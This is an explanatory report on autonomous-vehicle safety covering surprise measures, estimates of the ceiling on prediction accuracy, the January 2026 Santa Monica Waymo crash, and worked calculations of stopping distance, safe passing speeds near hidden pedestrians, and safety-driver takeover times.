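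The second measure, Antithesis, compares an old forecast with a new one about the same future moment. It counts only outcomes that were unlikely in the old forecast and are more likely in the new one. For example, a driver with an indicator on may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten to switch it off. Evidence for either leaves Antithesis at or near zero, because neither was unlikely in the old forecast. When a driver brakes suddenly, the forecast of the car's future position changes before its current position has changed much, so Antithesis can rise earlier than Residual Information.

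Dinparastdjadid and colleagues tried the measures on two events that Waymo's cars had recorded, in which one driver cut in abruptly and another stopped in the middle of a right turn. When they used an older forecast for comparison, the peak in Antithesis was higher and started earlier. The measured time of the surprise therefore depends partly on the forecast's age, which an operator should fix before comparing incidents. The two events demonstrate the idea, but they are too few to show how reliably it works.

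Reaction time can be measured from the moment the surprise begins, which gives real traffic a starting point it otherwise lacks. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driver that accumulates surprise, measured with Residual Information, and plans a new manoeuvre once the total crosses a threshold. The simulated driver closely reproduced the timing of human responses in driving-simulator studies. An operator could use the same starting point to estimate how much time a safety driver had to respond in a given incident.

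Surprise depends on the probability that one model gave an event, so a large surprise doesn't prove that the event was unpredictable. For example, a better model might have given a pedestrian's crossing a 40% chance two seconds earlier. To tell poor forecasting from real randomness, an operator needs an estimate of the highest accuracy prediction could reach.

### Estimating a ceiling from human judgment

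The simplest approach is to see how well people do. In *NightSteps*, Takken and You (2026) showed five licensed drivers 115 two-second clips of pedestrians at night in six cities. If the pedestrian crossed, the clip ended as they began to. On average, the drivers were right about whether the pedestrian would cross 88% of the time. ChatGPT 5.5 scored 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 60%, though both now have newer versions. Always answering "no" would have scored 72%.

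The highest possible accuracy must be at least as high as the best score achieved so far, so for clips like these it is probably around 88% or higher. It could be much higher, since it isn't limited by human skill. ChatGPT got all 20 clips from Tokyo right, while the drivers averaged 87%. That could be luck, because a predictor with 87% accuracy would get all 20 right about 6% of the time. The dataset also leaves out people walking along the pavement parallel to the car, as the boy was before he turned.

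Other researchers estimate the ceiling from how much people disagree. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) showed that averaging the probability of the less likely of two classes over a sample gives an unbiased estimate of the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach, provided the probabilities are right. To get these probabilities, researchers ask several people to label each case and use each class's share of the votes.

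*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proved that this makes the ceiling look too high when there are few voters. A single voter can't disagree with anyone, so the estimated error is zero. With five voters and a true probability of 0.4, the estimated error averages 30% instead of 40%. The understatement shrinks as voters are added, and the paper showed that it is at most 0.3 percentage points for one standard set of photographs with about 50 votes each.

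The votes can also make the estimated ceiling too low. The people who voted on those photographs saw shrunken copies, which were harder to recognise than the originals used to assign the official labels. The resulting estimate of the minimum error was higher than the 0.05% error rate of an existing network, so it could not be the true minimum.

Crossing prediction has a further problem, because people vote on what they expect and can all be wrong. If all five drivers wrongly answered "no" for a clip, it would count as having no uncertainty.

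Making the probabilities well calibrated isn't enough to solve this. In the invented example, 31% of pedestrians cross, so forecasting 31% for everyone is perfectly calibrated but implies a ceiling of only 69%. Ushio and colleagues show that isotonic calibration, which rescales the scores without changing their order, converges on the true ceiling if the scores rank the cases correctly.

### Estimating a ceiling from similar cases

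If two situations look the same to a predictor but end differently, it cannot get both right. A nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts that each case will end the same way as the most similar past case, can be used to estimate how much this limits accuracy. If the rule's error rate with unlimited data is *e*, the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any predictor could reach, lies between (1 − √(1 − 2*e*))/2 and *e*. In the invented example, *e* is about 20%, so the highest possible accuracy is between 80% and 89%.

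With limited data, the most similar past case may not be very similar. This causes extra errors, which make the estimated accuracy ceiling too low, especially with video, where each frame contains millions of values. Researchers usually compress the images first, but Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, point out that compression can discard useful information, which raises the Bayes error and so lowers the ceiling.

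Renggli and colleagues also found a way to test such estimates without knowing the true ceiling. They replace a known share of the labels with random ones, which lowers the ceiling by a predictable amount, and check whether the estimate falls by that amount. If the ceiling is 85% and coin flips replace 20% of the labels, the estimate should fall to 78%.

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *BER-PEF*, applied this test to records of people's movements, where the task is to predict the next place someone will go. One nearest-neighbour estimate was, on average, within about two percentage points of the accuracy of the best algorithm they tried. This agreement is reassuring, but all the algorithms could be missing the same pattern. Adding the time and the type of place raised accuracy in New York from 36% to about 40%, so location records alone did not contain all the useful information.

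An older method calculates the entropy of someone's past movements and converts it into a maximum accuracy. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a well-known estimate from this method that human movement is up to 93% predictable. Xu and colleagues found that a common version of the method gave maximums about 44 percentage points above the best accuracy their predictors achieved. Nearest-neighbour estimates on similar data suggest that the entropy method overestimates the maximum, though poor predictors could also produce a gap that large.

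Applied to the invented pedestrians, whose true ceiling is 85%, the methods give quite different answers even under ideal conditions.

| Method | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|
| Five voters per case, voting in proportion to the true probabilities | 88% |
| A calibrated forecast that is the same for everyone | 69% |
| Nearest neighbour with unlimited data | 80% to 89% |
| Entropy | At most 90% |

### Estimating a ceiling from how models improve

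Another approach is to train larger models on more data and see where accuracy levels off. In the largest published attempt for road users, Waymo trained 84 models on up to 447,000 hours of human driving (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*). The models were given five seconds of traffic and forecast the next eleven seconds for up to eight road users at once.

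The average surprisal of the best models fell as the researchers used more computing power, *C*. A curve of the form

average surprisal = *aC^b* + *L*

with *b* negative fitted the results much better than one without the constant *L*. If the curve continued in the same way, *L* would be the surprisal left over with unlimited computing, which could be the entropy of traffic itself.

Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that what they call "epistemic irreducible loss" (most researchers would say "aleatoric") comes mainly from the limited size of the dataset, overlapping training examples, and the basic information the models received, and they don't claim that it is a true limit. The models received the road layout, traffic lights, and each road user's position, speed, direction and size, but not gaze or posture. Even a true limit for these models could therefore underestimate the accuracy possible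 for a car that tracks where pedestrians are looking.

Extrapolated limits are also sensitive to small measurement errors. Suppose a model's average surprisal is 1.50, 1.25 and 1.125 bits at three computing budgets, each ten times the last. The improvement halves each time, so the extrapolated limit is 1.00. If the third measurement were 1.11 or 1.14 instead, a change of about 1%, the limit would be 0.93 or 1.05. Waymo's budgets spanned only slightly more than the hundredfold range in this example. In a smaller study of Waymo's public data, *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) also found that larger models did better when they had enough data, which suggests that motion forecasts can still improve.

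Waymo's researchers also had the models drive in simulation and counted failures. These also fell with more computing power, and a constant again helped describe the curve. But failures included making much more or much less progress than the human driver, as well as causing a collision, so the constant can't be used as a minimum crash rate.

### Letting a model withhold predictions

A model that can recognise its hardest cases should be more accurate on the rest if it skips them. In the invented example, skipping everyone standing at the kerb raises the highest possible accuracy on the rest to 96%. Ashayer and colleagues tried this with their crossing predictor, skipping the 20% of cases that looked riskiest. Accuracy rose from 89% to 94% on the first version of their dataset, and by a similar amount on the more varied second version.

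The reported figures imply that the network would have been right in about 70% of the skipped cases on the first version and 53% on the second, which is close to chance. But about two thirds of its errors on the second version were in cases it did not skip.

We can't infer the highest possible accuracy from these gains. The network estimated risk mainly by how far a case was from its training data, so it may have skipped people who were unfamiliar but easy to predict. A small gain may also mean that the network is bad at detecting its own errors.

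### Whether roadside sensors would raise the ceiling

A camera at a junction, or a message from another vehicle, could reveal someone whom the robotaxi's own sensors can't detect. In theory, this extra information can only raise the highest achievable accuracy or leave it unchanged, because a predictor can always ignore it. More training can't raise that limit. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) gives the strongly occluded pedestrian as an example of a case that a model may be unable to learn from one type of sensor.

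There is less practical evidence. The system that Abdelrahman and colleagues tested in Florida runs at 33 frames per second, and they propose using it to warn connected vehicles. But its published accuracy doesn't show how much earlier it would alert an approaching car to someone hidden from the car. They also cite work that used roadside lidar to predict crossings, including those away from junctions, half a second to three seconds ahead, which is closer to what was needed in the boy's case.

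Delays and gaps in coverage limit the benefit of roadside sensors. The Florida system updates its features every half-second. In that time, a child running at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres, most of the width of a parked car. A camera at the junction may also not see the pavement behind a van halfway down the street. An operator considering these sensors should therefore measure how often they detect a hidden person before its cars do, and by how many seconds. The argument for the sensors is sound, but so far it is a stronger reason to run a trial than to raise the speed limit.

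### When pedestrians react to the car

Pedestrians decide whether to cross partly by judging when the car will arrive. *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (2019) cites a 1955 study in which 85% of the gaps pedestrians accepted were between 5.3 and 9.4 seconds. It also describes a familiar exchange in which a pedestrian pauses and the driver then slows down. A car that slows because it predicts a crossing may prompt the pedestrian to cross.

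Road users' reactions to the car are easier to predict when the predictor has access to the car's plan. Suppose someone will cross with probability 0.8 if the car slows and 0.2 if it doesn't. An outside observer who thinks the car is equally likely to do either can predict whether the person will cross with only 50% accuracy, while a predictor given the plan can reach 80%. The predictor should therefore give the planner a separate forecast for each candidate speed.

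Predictors are harder to score when the car reacts to their alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 alarms would be followed by a failure if the car did not respond, but the car slows down after every alarm and prevents eight of the ten failures. The log will then show two correct alarms and 98 false ones, so the measured precision will be 2% instead of 10%. An operator can correct for this by replaying the alarms in simulation without the slowdown, but the simulated pedestrians have to react realistically. In Waymo's scaling study, some of the simulated road users could react to the car, while others repeated their recorded movements.

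None of this helps much with a child who runs out without looking. The child's path doesn't depend on the car, so the car's plan adds nothing to the forecast.

### Whether the remaining failures are harder to predict

Developers fix the failures they can recognise. If those are the easiest to predict, the failures that remain will be harder to predict, so a predictor's recall will fall as the car improves.

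In the earlier example, a predictor caught 95% of the 80 disengagements from difficult scenes and 50% of the 20 from sudden acts, or 86% overall. If developers prevent 60 of the 80 disengagements from difficult scenes, the same predictor catches 29 of the remaining 40, or 73%. If they prevent all 80, recall falls to 50%. Precision also falls because failures are rarer.

Rarity also makes it harder to train a replacement. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, consider a network for which only one moment in a million is informative about danger. Under their assumptions, the signal used to improve the network has at least a million times the variance it would have if the network trained only on informative moments. They recommend training on near-misses as well as crashes, though developers first have to decide which moments count.

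But this uncertainty is reducible. A rare failure may be perfectly predictable once someone has seen it, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* notes that some rare cases are easy for a network even if they were absent from its development data. Developers also may not fix predictable failures first. Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after a software fix, even though the buses ran on a timetable. New software and new cities can also introduce failures that are easy to predict.

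The argument is therefore plausible for a mature fleet on familiar streets, but much weaker for an expanding fleet. An operator can test this by training a predictor on the same number of failures from each software release and comparing recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 86% to 73%, the operator would need about 140 more failures from each release for testing, so it would have to use hard braking or near-misses instead of crashes.

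### Ceilings for deployed vehicles

None of these studies measured an accuracy ceiling for predicting the failures of deployed vehicles, and it isn't known whether any operator has done so privately. Xu and colleagues come closest in method, but they study where people go next. Waymo's constant applies to road users near a car, but it describes their movements rather than vehicle failures, and it may not be a true limit. Any claim that failure prediction has reached its ceiling, or is far below it, is therefore a guess for now.

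An operator with a large fleet could roughly estimate the highest possible accuracy for one kind of situation by searching its logs for similar passes. Suppose it finds 30,000 passes on which a child was walking beside parked vehicles at a similar distance and speed, and the child ran out on three of them. The chance of a child running out is about one in 10,000, with a 95% interval from roughly one in 48,000 to one in 3,400. An alarm that used only the features these passes share could not be right more often than that.

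The operator can then add one feature at a time, such as where the child was looking or whether a friend was across the road, and check whether it distinguishes the three passes from the rest. With only three passes, a difference could easily appear by chance, so any feature that seems to work needs testing on new passes. If no feature distinguishes them, a better alarm is unlikely to help, and the operator has to rely on how fast the car passes the van.

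## Choosing speed where people may step out unseen

An operator can decide how fast its cars pass a van, even if the cars can't tell which child will run out from behind it. A slower car needs less distance to stop, and if it can't stop in time, it hits the person at a lower speed. Simple arithmetic gives the size of both effects.

### Stopping distance

Between the moment someone comes into view and the moment the brakes take hold, a car keeps moving at full speed. It then slows at a rate that depends mainly on the tyres and the road. With speed *v*, delay *t* and braking rate *a*,

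stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

The table assumes braking at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues use a similar maximum of 8.3 m/s² for human drivers in an emergency. The 0.2-second delay is an assumption about what an automated system might achieve. The other two delays are textbook figures for people: 0.7 seconds for a driver who expects the hazard and 1.5 seconds for one surprised by something entering the road.

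| Speed | 0.2 s delay | 0.7 s delay | 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2.1 m | 4.4 m | 8.0 m |
| 15 mph | 4.2 m | 7.5 m | 12.9 m |
| 20 mph | 6.8 m | 11.3 m | 18.4 m |
| 25 mph | 10.0 m | 15.6 m | 24.6 m |
| 30 mph | 13.9 m | 20.6 m | 31.4 m |

In the example of the boy and the van, the robotaxi is doing 25 mph when the boy appears ten metres ahead. With a 0.2-second delay before braking, it needs almost exactly ten metres to stop. If the delay is a tenth of a second longer, the robotaxi hits him at about 10 mph, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. At 20 mph with the 0.2-second delay, it would stop with three metres to spare. On a wet road that halved the braking rate, it would need about 18 metres to stop from 25 mph.

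The human columns show a range and can't predict how a particular driver will react in a particular situation. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) argues against using fixed reaction times because people respond faster in more urgent situations. In experiments where the vehicle ahead braked, average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap between the vehicles when braking began explained most of the variation.

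### The Santa Monica crash

The Santa Monica crash of 23 January 2026 is the best-documented case of a robotaxi hitting a child who had been out of sight. The NTSB's preliminary account draws on video from the car and a school surveillance camera.

At about 8:30 in the morning, a Waymo robotaxi dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of an elementary school on Pearl Street. It turned left into 24th Street and drove north with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the junction with Pearl Street. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one by the right rear door, on the side away from the robotaxi. She went towards the front of the vehicle and quickly crossed the road between it and a Chevrolet Suburban stopped ahead.

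The robotaxi was doing 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight, so she had almost crossed in front of it. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and the car slowed to under 6 mph before contact. The federal crash report, in the copy from Platform Aeronaut, also lists 6 mph, but Waymo wrote that report too. The NTSB has so far confirmed only the 17 mph figure.

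The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph. A 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, a distance the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The NTSB hasn't published the car's speed inside the school zone. The car could have left the zone at exactly 15 mph and reached 17 by accelerating gently, so its speed at the crash doesn't show that it broke the school zone's limit.

NHTSA (2026) opened its own investigation on 28 January. Its notice mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB describes a queue. The difference hardly matters for choosing a speed, because on either account children were getting out of stationary cars in the road. Police said the girl was outside an available crosswalk and away from the guard, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases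 preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. That may matter for legal fault, but children at drop-off often cross in the wrong place.

Neither the NTSB nor NHTSA appears to have published conclusions from its investigation by early December 2026. The NTSB released its preliminary account on 3 March and has not yet determined the probable cause. NHTSA is examining how the software is meant to behave around schools, whether it obeys posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. It asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and detect groups of children, but the public copy of Waymo's reply omits the answers.

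### A quarter of a second and two miles an hour

Waymo also said that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The published speeds allow a rough reconstruction. The figures that follow are illustrative and assume constant braking at 8 m/s², a 0.2-second delay for the robotaxi, and contact at exactly 6 mph.

Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres and 0.6 seconds. Adding the delay puts the robotaxi about 4.7 metres from the point of contact, and 0.8 seconds from the impact, when the girl came into view. A child running at 3 metres per second covers 2.4 metres in that time, which is about the distance from the side of the queue to the robotaxi's far headlight.

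A driver who slowed only to 14 mph would have braked for the last 1.2 metres. The robotaxi therefore started braking two metres earlier, which at 17 mph is about a quarter of a second. That quarter of a second is the robotaxi's whole advantage in Waymo's comparison, and some of it may come from how quickly the brakes reach full force rather than how quickly the driver notices.

We can now change the approach speed while keeping the 4.7 metres and both delays the same.

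| Approach speed | Robotaxi hits at | Attentive human hits at |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph |
| 20 mph | 13 mph | 19 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops half a metre short | 10 mph |
| 12 mph | stops | stops |

At 15 mph the robotaxi would have stopped in time. This holds for any assumed delay and braking rate, provided they are the same at both speeds. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units, while stopping from 15 mph takes only 15² = 225. The slower car also travels less far during the delay.

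It depends on the girl coming into view at the same distance. A car that had driven more slowly since the turn would have been further back when she ran out, with more room. She might also have cleared its path before it arrived.

Fast reactions here turned a 14 mph impact into a 6 mph one, which has less than a fifth of the energy. But driving 2 mph slower would probably have prevented the impact altogether, and would have added less than two seconds per 100 metres to the journey of an empty car.

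### The attentive-driver model

Waymo didn't name the model behind its 14 mph figure. The description fits one that its researchers call NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. A conflict here means a situation in which people will collide unless someone brakes or swerves. Scanlon and colleagues describe how the model works:

1. An analyst marks when the first evidence appeared that another road user was doing something unexpected, and when that evidence became clear.
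2. A statistical model, fitted to human crashes and near-crashes, turns the time between those two points into a response time. If the evidence builds up slowly, the simulated driver responds later.
3. The simulated driver brakes, with the force building up over about 0.3 seconds to a maximum of 8.3 m/s². In other runs it also swerves left or right.
4. The analyst compares the outcome with what the automated car did.

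This is a demanding standard for reactions, because the simulated driver is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Scanlon and colleagues say nobody drives this consistently. They tested the model on reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, in cases where Waymo's car had to respond to another road user. In 16 simulated conflicts, Waymo's software prevented 12 crashes and the attentive driver prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the attentive driver. With only 16 cases, the two-crash difference could be due to chance, although the software had the lower injury risk in every case. Waymo also uses the model as a pass mark in its scenario tests, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing*.

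The simulated driver has the same speed and position as the robotaxi until the conflict starts. Waymo's researchers chose this deliberately, so the model measures only collision avoidance, meaning emergency braking and swerving. They distinguish this from conflict avoidance, meaning the choices that keep a driver out of emergencies, such as keeping to the speed limit and "managing occlusions".

The Chandler results suggest that conflict avoidance prevents more crashes than emergency manoeuvres do. Waymo's software was in the responding role in 39 simulations and avoided the crash in 32 of them (82%). Only 12 of those 32 required an emergency manoeuvre, so the published figures imply that ordinary driving, with no hard braking or swerving, prevented the other 20.

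### Whether 17 mph showed appropriate caution

Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo compared its car with the wrong driver. He thinks a careful and competent driver would have seen a chaotic school drop-off and slowed down before any child ran out. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

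The first row of the last table shows why this objection matters. If the robotaxi had passed the queue at 25 mph, it would have hit the girl at 21 mph, and the attentive human in the model would have hit her at 25 mph. Waymo could have made the same favourable comparison after a far worse crash, because a benchmark that copies the car's approach speed can't show that the speed was too high.

NHTSA is investigating this wider question of whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", as its notice puts it, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Waymo may well be right about the narrower question. The two sides disagree only about whether the comparison should begin when the girl appeared or when the queue came into view.

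For an operator choosing speeds, the regulator's question is the more useful one, but the answer for Waymo's car is still unclear. The car was travelling 8 mph below the posted limit. It may have slowed because of the queue or still been picking up speed after the turn. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, which could show what the girl was doing before she emerged. Records of how fast careful human drivers pass the same queue at drop-off would also help.

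Waymo has since announced a successor, ReD (Reference Driver), which it says can model how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids entering a conflict (Waymo, 2026). If so, ReD could supply the missing half of the comparison, an approach speed that doesn't come from the robotaxi. But the evidence so far doesn't cover pedestrians. Schumann and colleagues, who developed the research model behind ReD, tested that model on a braking vehicle ahead, an oncoming vehicle crossing into the lane, and a vehicle failing to yield at an intersection. Before anyone uses ReD to judge a crash like the one in Santa Monica, its developers should check that it slows beside parked cars and queues about as much as careful drivers do.

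### Planning for people who may be hidden

A planner can allow for hidden people without predicting whether anyone is there. It identifies the parts of the road edge that the vehicle's sensors can't see, and assumes that a person at the nearest edge of each blind area might run out at a certain speed. It then picks a path and speed that would leave the vehicle room to respond.

Suppose the robotaxi passes a parked van, leaving a gap *g* between the van's side and its own. A child runs out from in front of the van at speed *u* and comes into view on clearing the van's side. The child reaches the robotaxi's path *g*/*u* seconds later. In the worst case, the robotaxi would arrive at that same instant if it didn't brake, so its distance when the child appears is *vg*/*u*. It can stop within that distance only if

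*v* ≤ 2*a*(*g*/*u* − *t*).

If the child appears any later, the car can keep going and its front will pass before the child reaches its path, although the child may still run into its side. The table gives the highest speed that meets this condition, again with braking at 8 m/s². The adult walks at 1.4 m/s and the child runs at 3 m/s.

| Gap beside the van | Walking adult, 0.2 s delay | Running child, 0.2 s delay | Running child, 0.7 s delay |
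|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 18 mph | 5 mph | none |
| 1.5 m | 31 mph | 11 mph | none |
| 2.0 m | 44 mph | 17 mph | none |
| 2.5 m | 57 mph | 23 mph | 5 mph |

Each extra half-metre of gap protects the running child about as much as driving 6 mph slower. Where there is room, moving over within the lane can therefore protect people as much as slowing down, without adding time to the trip. After a Zoox robotaxi hit an opening car door in January 2026, Zoox called the contact unavoidable. Koopman asks whether a careful driver would have expected the door to open, and slowed or moved left. However, moving away from a parked van may bring the car closer to oncoming traffic or to people on the other side.

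The last column shows that even an alert human driver can't meet this standard with a gap of two metres or less. Human drivers pass parked vans at 20 or 25 mph all the time, and nearly always do so without hitting anyone because children rarely run out at the worst moment. A robotaxi that met the standard everywhere would have to pass parked cars at 5 mph whenever the gap was a metre. On a street lined with parked cars, that would add almost ten minutes per mile compared with driving at 25 mph. An operator therefore has to decide where to assume that a child may run out, and where it is reasonable to assume that an adult may walk out, or that nobody will.

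### Which acts count as foreseeable

Rules for automated driving usually base this decision on reasonable foreseeability. A type of act can be foreseeable even when nobody could predict the particular instance. If a child runs out on one in 10,000 passes, this will happen about once a month, on average, in a fleet that makes 10,000 such passes a month. Koopman says of the Santa Monica crash that a child appearing between stopped cars at school drop-off is not an exotic event.

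Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that Mobileye researchers proposed in 2017, builds on this idea. Scanlon and colleagues describe it as constraints that keep a vehicle out of situations where a collision has become unavoidable. One of its principles is to be careful where visibility is limited. The developer assumes limits on how others will reasonably behave, such as a top speed for a hidden pedestrian, and the vehicle must be able to cope with any behavior within those limits.

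The permitted speed then depends on the assumed limits. With a gap of 1.5 metres, the earlier formula allows 31 mph if the developer assumes that hidden pedestrians walk, and 11 mph if the developer assumes they may run. A car could comply with the rule under either assumption, so a regulator or insurer told that a car follows such a rule should ask what pedestrian speed the developer assumed for a school street.

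The published standards leave much of this open. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard from 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model should make about other road users, but developers choose the values. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping prohibits the system from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It defines "preventable" using a model of a human driver with a fixed response time. Scanlon and colleagues criticise this approach because real response times depend on the situation. The regulation was also written for motorways, so it offers little guidance on children stepping out from between parked cars.

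Posted speed limits are a more concrete standard, but they don't closely match where the hazard is. In Santa Monica the lower limit ended about 40 feet before the point of impact, though the queue of cars continued. An operator can extend its own lower limit past the legal boundary to cover the usual length of the drop-off queue, and have the car apply the same limit whenever it detects a line of stationary cars near a school at drop-off time. Operators may also need to check that their cars obey the posted limits. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the limits in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to video, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

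### What slowing costs

Of the drawbacks of slowing down, lost travel time is the easiest to calculate. A robotaxi that slows from 25 to 15 mph to pass a 60-metre queue, braking and accelerating gently at 1.5 m/s², loses about five seconds. If a child runs out in front of the car on one pass in 10,000, an operator that slows its cars on every pass accepts roughly 13 vehicle-hours of delay for each time this happens at 15 mph instead of 25.

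The formula from the previous example also gives the benefit of slowing down, here for a one-metre gap. At 25 mph, there is a 0.57-second period in which the front of the car would hit a child who came into view. At 15 mph the period is 0.29 seconds, so slowing prevents about half of these collisions. The worst impact speed drops from 22 mph to 12 mph. Few operators would object to spending 26 vehicle-hours to prevent a collision with a child. If children ran out on one pass in ten million instead, preventing a collision would take 26,000 vehicle-hours, and other precautions might do more good. The operator learns which kind of street it is dealing with from a base-rate warning.

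Rear-end crashes are a more serious objection, whoever is at fault, since they already make up nearly half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell*, mentions an August 2026 incident in Denver in which an empty Waymo stopped suddenly in the street and set off a chain-reaction crash involving three human-driven vehicles. This may be the crash described earlier, in which a robotaxi yielded to a pedestrian.

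The danger comes mainly from stopping hard, and slowing early makes hard stops less likely. Suppose a driver follows the robotaxi at 25 mph, one second behind, takes 1.5 seconds to react, and then brakes as hard as the robotaxi does. If the robotaxi makes an emergency stop, that driver hits it at about 21 mph. If it slows to 15 mph at a gentle 2 m/s², the gap shrinks from 11 metres to 4.5, but the cars don't collide. If the driver then followed one second behind at 15 mph, an emergency stop would still cause a crash, but the impact would be at 15 mph instead of 21.

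An operator should therefore have its cars begin to slow well before a queue or a parked van, and should penalize hard braking with a vehicle close behind when it tunes the software. Emergency braking is still right when a child is in the road, because seat belts, airbags and a metal shell protect a car's occupants but not the child.

Slow robotaxis also hold up the traffic behind them. A five-second delay to a robotaxi and four cars following it adds up to 25 vehicle-seconds, which would still be a small delay to accept outside a school. The greater risk may be that an impatient driver overtakes the robotaxi and passes the same queue faster, on the wrong side of the road. None of the crash records described here shows how often this happens. An operator can measure it with its own cameras by comparing how often other drivers overtake its cars at 15 and at 20 mph.

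### A fall in plain view

A predictor can also miss what people in plain sight will do. On Friday 28 August 2026, a father and his two-year-old daughter were crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco, in full view, when she fell. The street is part of the city's Slow Street network, which pedestrians and cyclists use heavily.

The father and Waymo disagree about what happened next. He says a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign began to move into the intersection just as she stumbled. He rushed forward with her stroller to put himself between her and the car, and it stopped about 13 feet away. He told the *San Francisco Chronicle*, which Maxwell cites, that the car seemed to have detected them and was displaying a signal that it was yielding, but he didn't wait to see whether it would. Waymo says its sensors had detected them both and the car had stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of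 it.

The published accounts don't show which of them is right. A car pulling away from a stop sign is moving slowly enough to stop within 13 feet (4 metres). With a 0.2-second delay, the robotaxi could have stopped within that distance from any speed up to about 14 mph. It could probably have avoided her if its software recognised a toddler lying on the road as a person, but the father had no way of knowing whether it had.

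No crossing predictor could reasonably have forecast the fall. A network trained on crossing pedestrians would have predicted that the girl would keep walking, and a planner that relied on that forecast might have started moving to pass behind her. But toddlers do fall over, and an adult who drops something may turn back. The planner can allow for all of this by always waiting until everyone has left the car's path with some margin, however confident the forecast.

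The rule would delay the car by a second or two at each occupied crossing. If the car has to creep forward earlier, for instance to see round a parked vehicle, its speed matters more than its forecast. It can stop in 0.8 metres from 5 mph, but needs 2.1 metres from 10 mph.

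## Deploying safety drivers

Driving slowly also gives a person at the wheel more time to step in. Suppose a car travelling at speed *v* will hit someone in *T* seconds unless somebody brakes. To stop in time, a safety driver has to get the brakes on within

*T* − *v*/(2*a*)

seconds, where *a* is the braking rate. The table uses 8 m/s², as before. Its last row assumes that the man in Dallas had walked on into the robotaxi's lane.

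| Case | Car's speed | Time to impact | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy runs out, ten metres ahead | 25 mph | 0.9 s | 0.2 s |
| Another driver fails to brake for a red light | 25 mph | 1.7 s | 1.0 s |
| A woman walks across a wide road in Tempe | 45 mph | 3.7 s | 2.4 s |
| The man in Dallas steps off the far kerb | 24 mph | 4.3 s | 3.6 s |

With the textbook reaction times from the last section (0.7 seconds for an expected hazard, 1.5 seconds for a surprise), a safety driver who is watching the road can stop for people walking across in plain view, and sometimes for a red-light runner. Even an alert driver would react too late to stop for the boy, braking for only the last two metres and hitting him at about 21 mph.

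### How long a takeover takes

A driver who isn't watching needs an alarm, then time to look up, understand the scene and act. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alarm to the first deliberate steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). A driver who took that long would have acted in time only in the case of the man in Dallas.

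Only one of the 520 average takeover times was above 8.7 seconds, according to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), but individual takeovers can take much longer. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, which measured about 300 takeovers, the mean was 3.98 seconds, the standard deviation 1.85 seconds and the slowest 16.3 seconds. If such times follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for data with a long tail of slow responses, about one takeover in 20 lasts longer than 7.5 seconds.

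Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to take over when they were holding a device or doing something else that needed their eyes, when the situation was less urgent, and when the alarm was only visual. Drivers who had already been through a takeover in the same experiment were faster. Age had no consistent effect.

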